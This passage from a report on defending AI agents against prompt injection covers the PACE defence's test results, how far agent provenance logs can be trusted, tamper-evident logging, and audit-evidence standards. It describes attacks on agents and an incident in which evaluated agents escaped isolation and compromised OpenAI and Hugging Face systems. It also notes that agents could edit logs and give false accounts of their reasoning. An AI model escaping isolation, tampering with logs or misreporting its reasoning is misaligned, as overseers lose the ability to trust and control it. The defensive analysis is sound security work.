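| None | 37.4% | 41.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Path check | 0.0% | 31.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Effect check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| Path and effect checks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.2% | 36.7% |
| Effect check and boundary adaptation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.2% | 31.7% |
| All three | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

The effect check provided most of the security. The path check alone stopped the AgentDojo attacks, but it also stopped most of the agent's work. Adding it to the effect check made little difference, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the full combination to be more secure than the smaller ones. This is unsurprising in a version where the effect check can overrule the path check.

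With all three components, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed in these cases fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, but it fell by only about three points for the same model on the full benchmark. The selected cases had a different mix of tasks, so PACE's effect on task completion depends heavily on what users ask for.

In a separate test, an automated attacker revised its text after each failure. It reached 21 of 30 goals against an undefended agent and none against PACE. With only 30 goals, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. All 30 goals were outside what the user had authorised, the kind of attack the effect check is designed to stop. The test provides little evidence about attacks that stay within the user's permission, such as supplying a false account number for Alice.

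### Can the record be trusted?

All of these arrangements rely on a record of where data came from. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues sort the links in such a record by how they came to exist:

- **Instrumented** links come from the software that runs the agent. For example, it logs that the banking tool returned an account number.
- **Inferred** links come from a person or model that examines the run later. The claim that a payment depended on a web page is usually of this kind, as are the matches that NeuroTaint finds between reworded texts.
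- **Declared** links come from the agent itself, such as a citation or a stated reason for an action.

Declared links are the weakest because, as the tests of citations and hints showed, an agent's account of what it used can be wrong. Inferred links are only as reliable as the judgment or experiment behind them. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend against giving a single accuracy figure for a record that mixes these kinds of links. The difference also matters for assigning blame, because any claim that one agent's message caused another's bad payment is inferred.

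Even an accurate record is of little use if somebody can change it afterwards. Wang and colleagues looked for systems whose records are tamper-evident (later changes would be noticeable) or attested (backed by some assurance of their integrity). They found neither protection in the published descriptions of the provenance and monitoring systems they compared. Some of the systems may have one, but an outside auditor can't assume so. If a company keeps the only log of its agent's actions, the auditor has to trust the company not to have edited it.

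Li and colleagues describe how to make PACE's log tamper-evident, although the system they tested doesn't include this. Each entry gets a tag, a short code that only someone with a secret key can compute:

tag(n) = MAC(key, tag(n − 1) followed by entry n)

MAC stands for message authentication code. Suppose entry 5 records that an account number came from a web page, and an attacker changes "web page" to "bank". The tag on entry 5 no longer matches, and the attacker can't compute a new one without the key. Each tag also depends on the one before it, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. An attacker could still cut entries off the end, so the design also protects the latest tag from being replaced with an older one.

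The chain doesn't protect against whoever holds the key, since that person can rewrite the log and compute new tags. PACE's design keeps the key away from the components that build the graph and propose the cut, but an outside auditor would also need to know who else has it. The chain also doesn't ensure that the original entries are true. If the software labels a web page as a bank reply, the tags will preserve the mistake.

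*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore says that labels, and the software that spreads and enforces them, must resist tampering, and it treats the model as a possible attacker of both. The paper describes an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Such an agent might also be able to alter a log stored within its reach.

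### How financial auditors weigh evidence

Financial auditors must decide how far to trust records that somebody else keeps. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1105* requires the evidence used in audits of public companies to be both reliable and relevant. Reliability depends largely on where the evidence came from. For instance, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. Relevance depends on how the evidence relates to the claim the auditor is testing.

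A reliable source is therefore not enough. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of ISA 500, gives the example of an auditor who inspects a company's physical assets. The inspection can be good evidence that the assets exist, but it doesn't necessarily show that the company owns them or what they are worth. Similarly, a log can be good evidence that an account number came from the bank without showing that the user meant to pay that Alice.

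Reliability and relevance can also conflict, according to PCAOB staff guidance quoted in CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company's performance supported*. If an overseer is checking whether a model lied, the model's written reasoning is highly relevant but not very reliable, because the model wrote it. The log of its tool calls is more reliable but may have little bearing on what the model believed.

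ISA 500 also explains that a test's relevance can depend on the kind of error the auditor is looking for. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts can check the debts in its books. Checking recorded debts won't reveal any that the company left out, so an auditor looking for those examines unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements instead.

The same reasoning applies to labels that miss untrusted text. Reviewing flagged actions can reveal needless flags but not untrusted text that the labels missed. A random sample of cleared actions doesn't help much when attacks are rare. If 10 attacks are hidden among about 80,000 cleared actions, a sample of 1,000 has only about a one-in-eight chance of including any. Overseers could instead plant harmless test instructions in emails, web pages and saved notes, then check whether the resulting actions carry an untrusted label.

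A recent addition to AS 1105 covers outside information that reaches the auditor through the company, such as an electronic bank statement. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must also test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. According to PCAOB (2025), this rule applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. A tool reply in an AI company's log raises the same problem, because a bank may have written the reply, but the company stored it and could have changed it.

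The IAASB, the board that sets ISA 500, is also revising the international rules. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for judging relevance and reliability, and address the growing use of technology in business and auditing. The board plans to finish the new standards in late 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

When evidence from two sources conflicts, both AS 1105 and ISA 500 require the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict. The tested version of PACE instead lets the effect check overrule the path check automatically. Asking the user about each conflict would be closer to what auditors do, but it would work only if conflicts were rare. In the AgentDyn cases, the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, so users would face constant questions and might soon approve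 calls without reading the questions.
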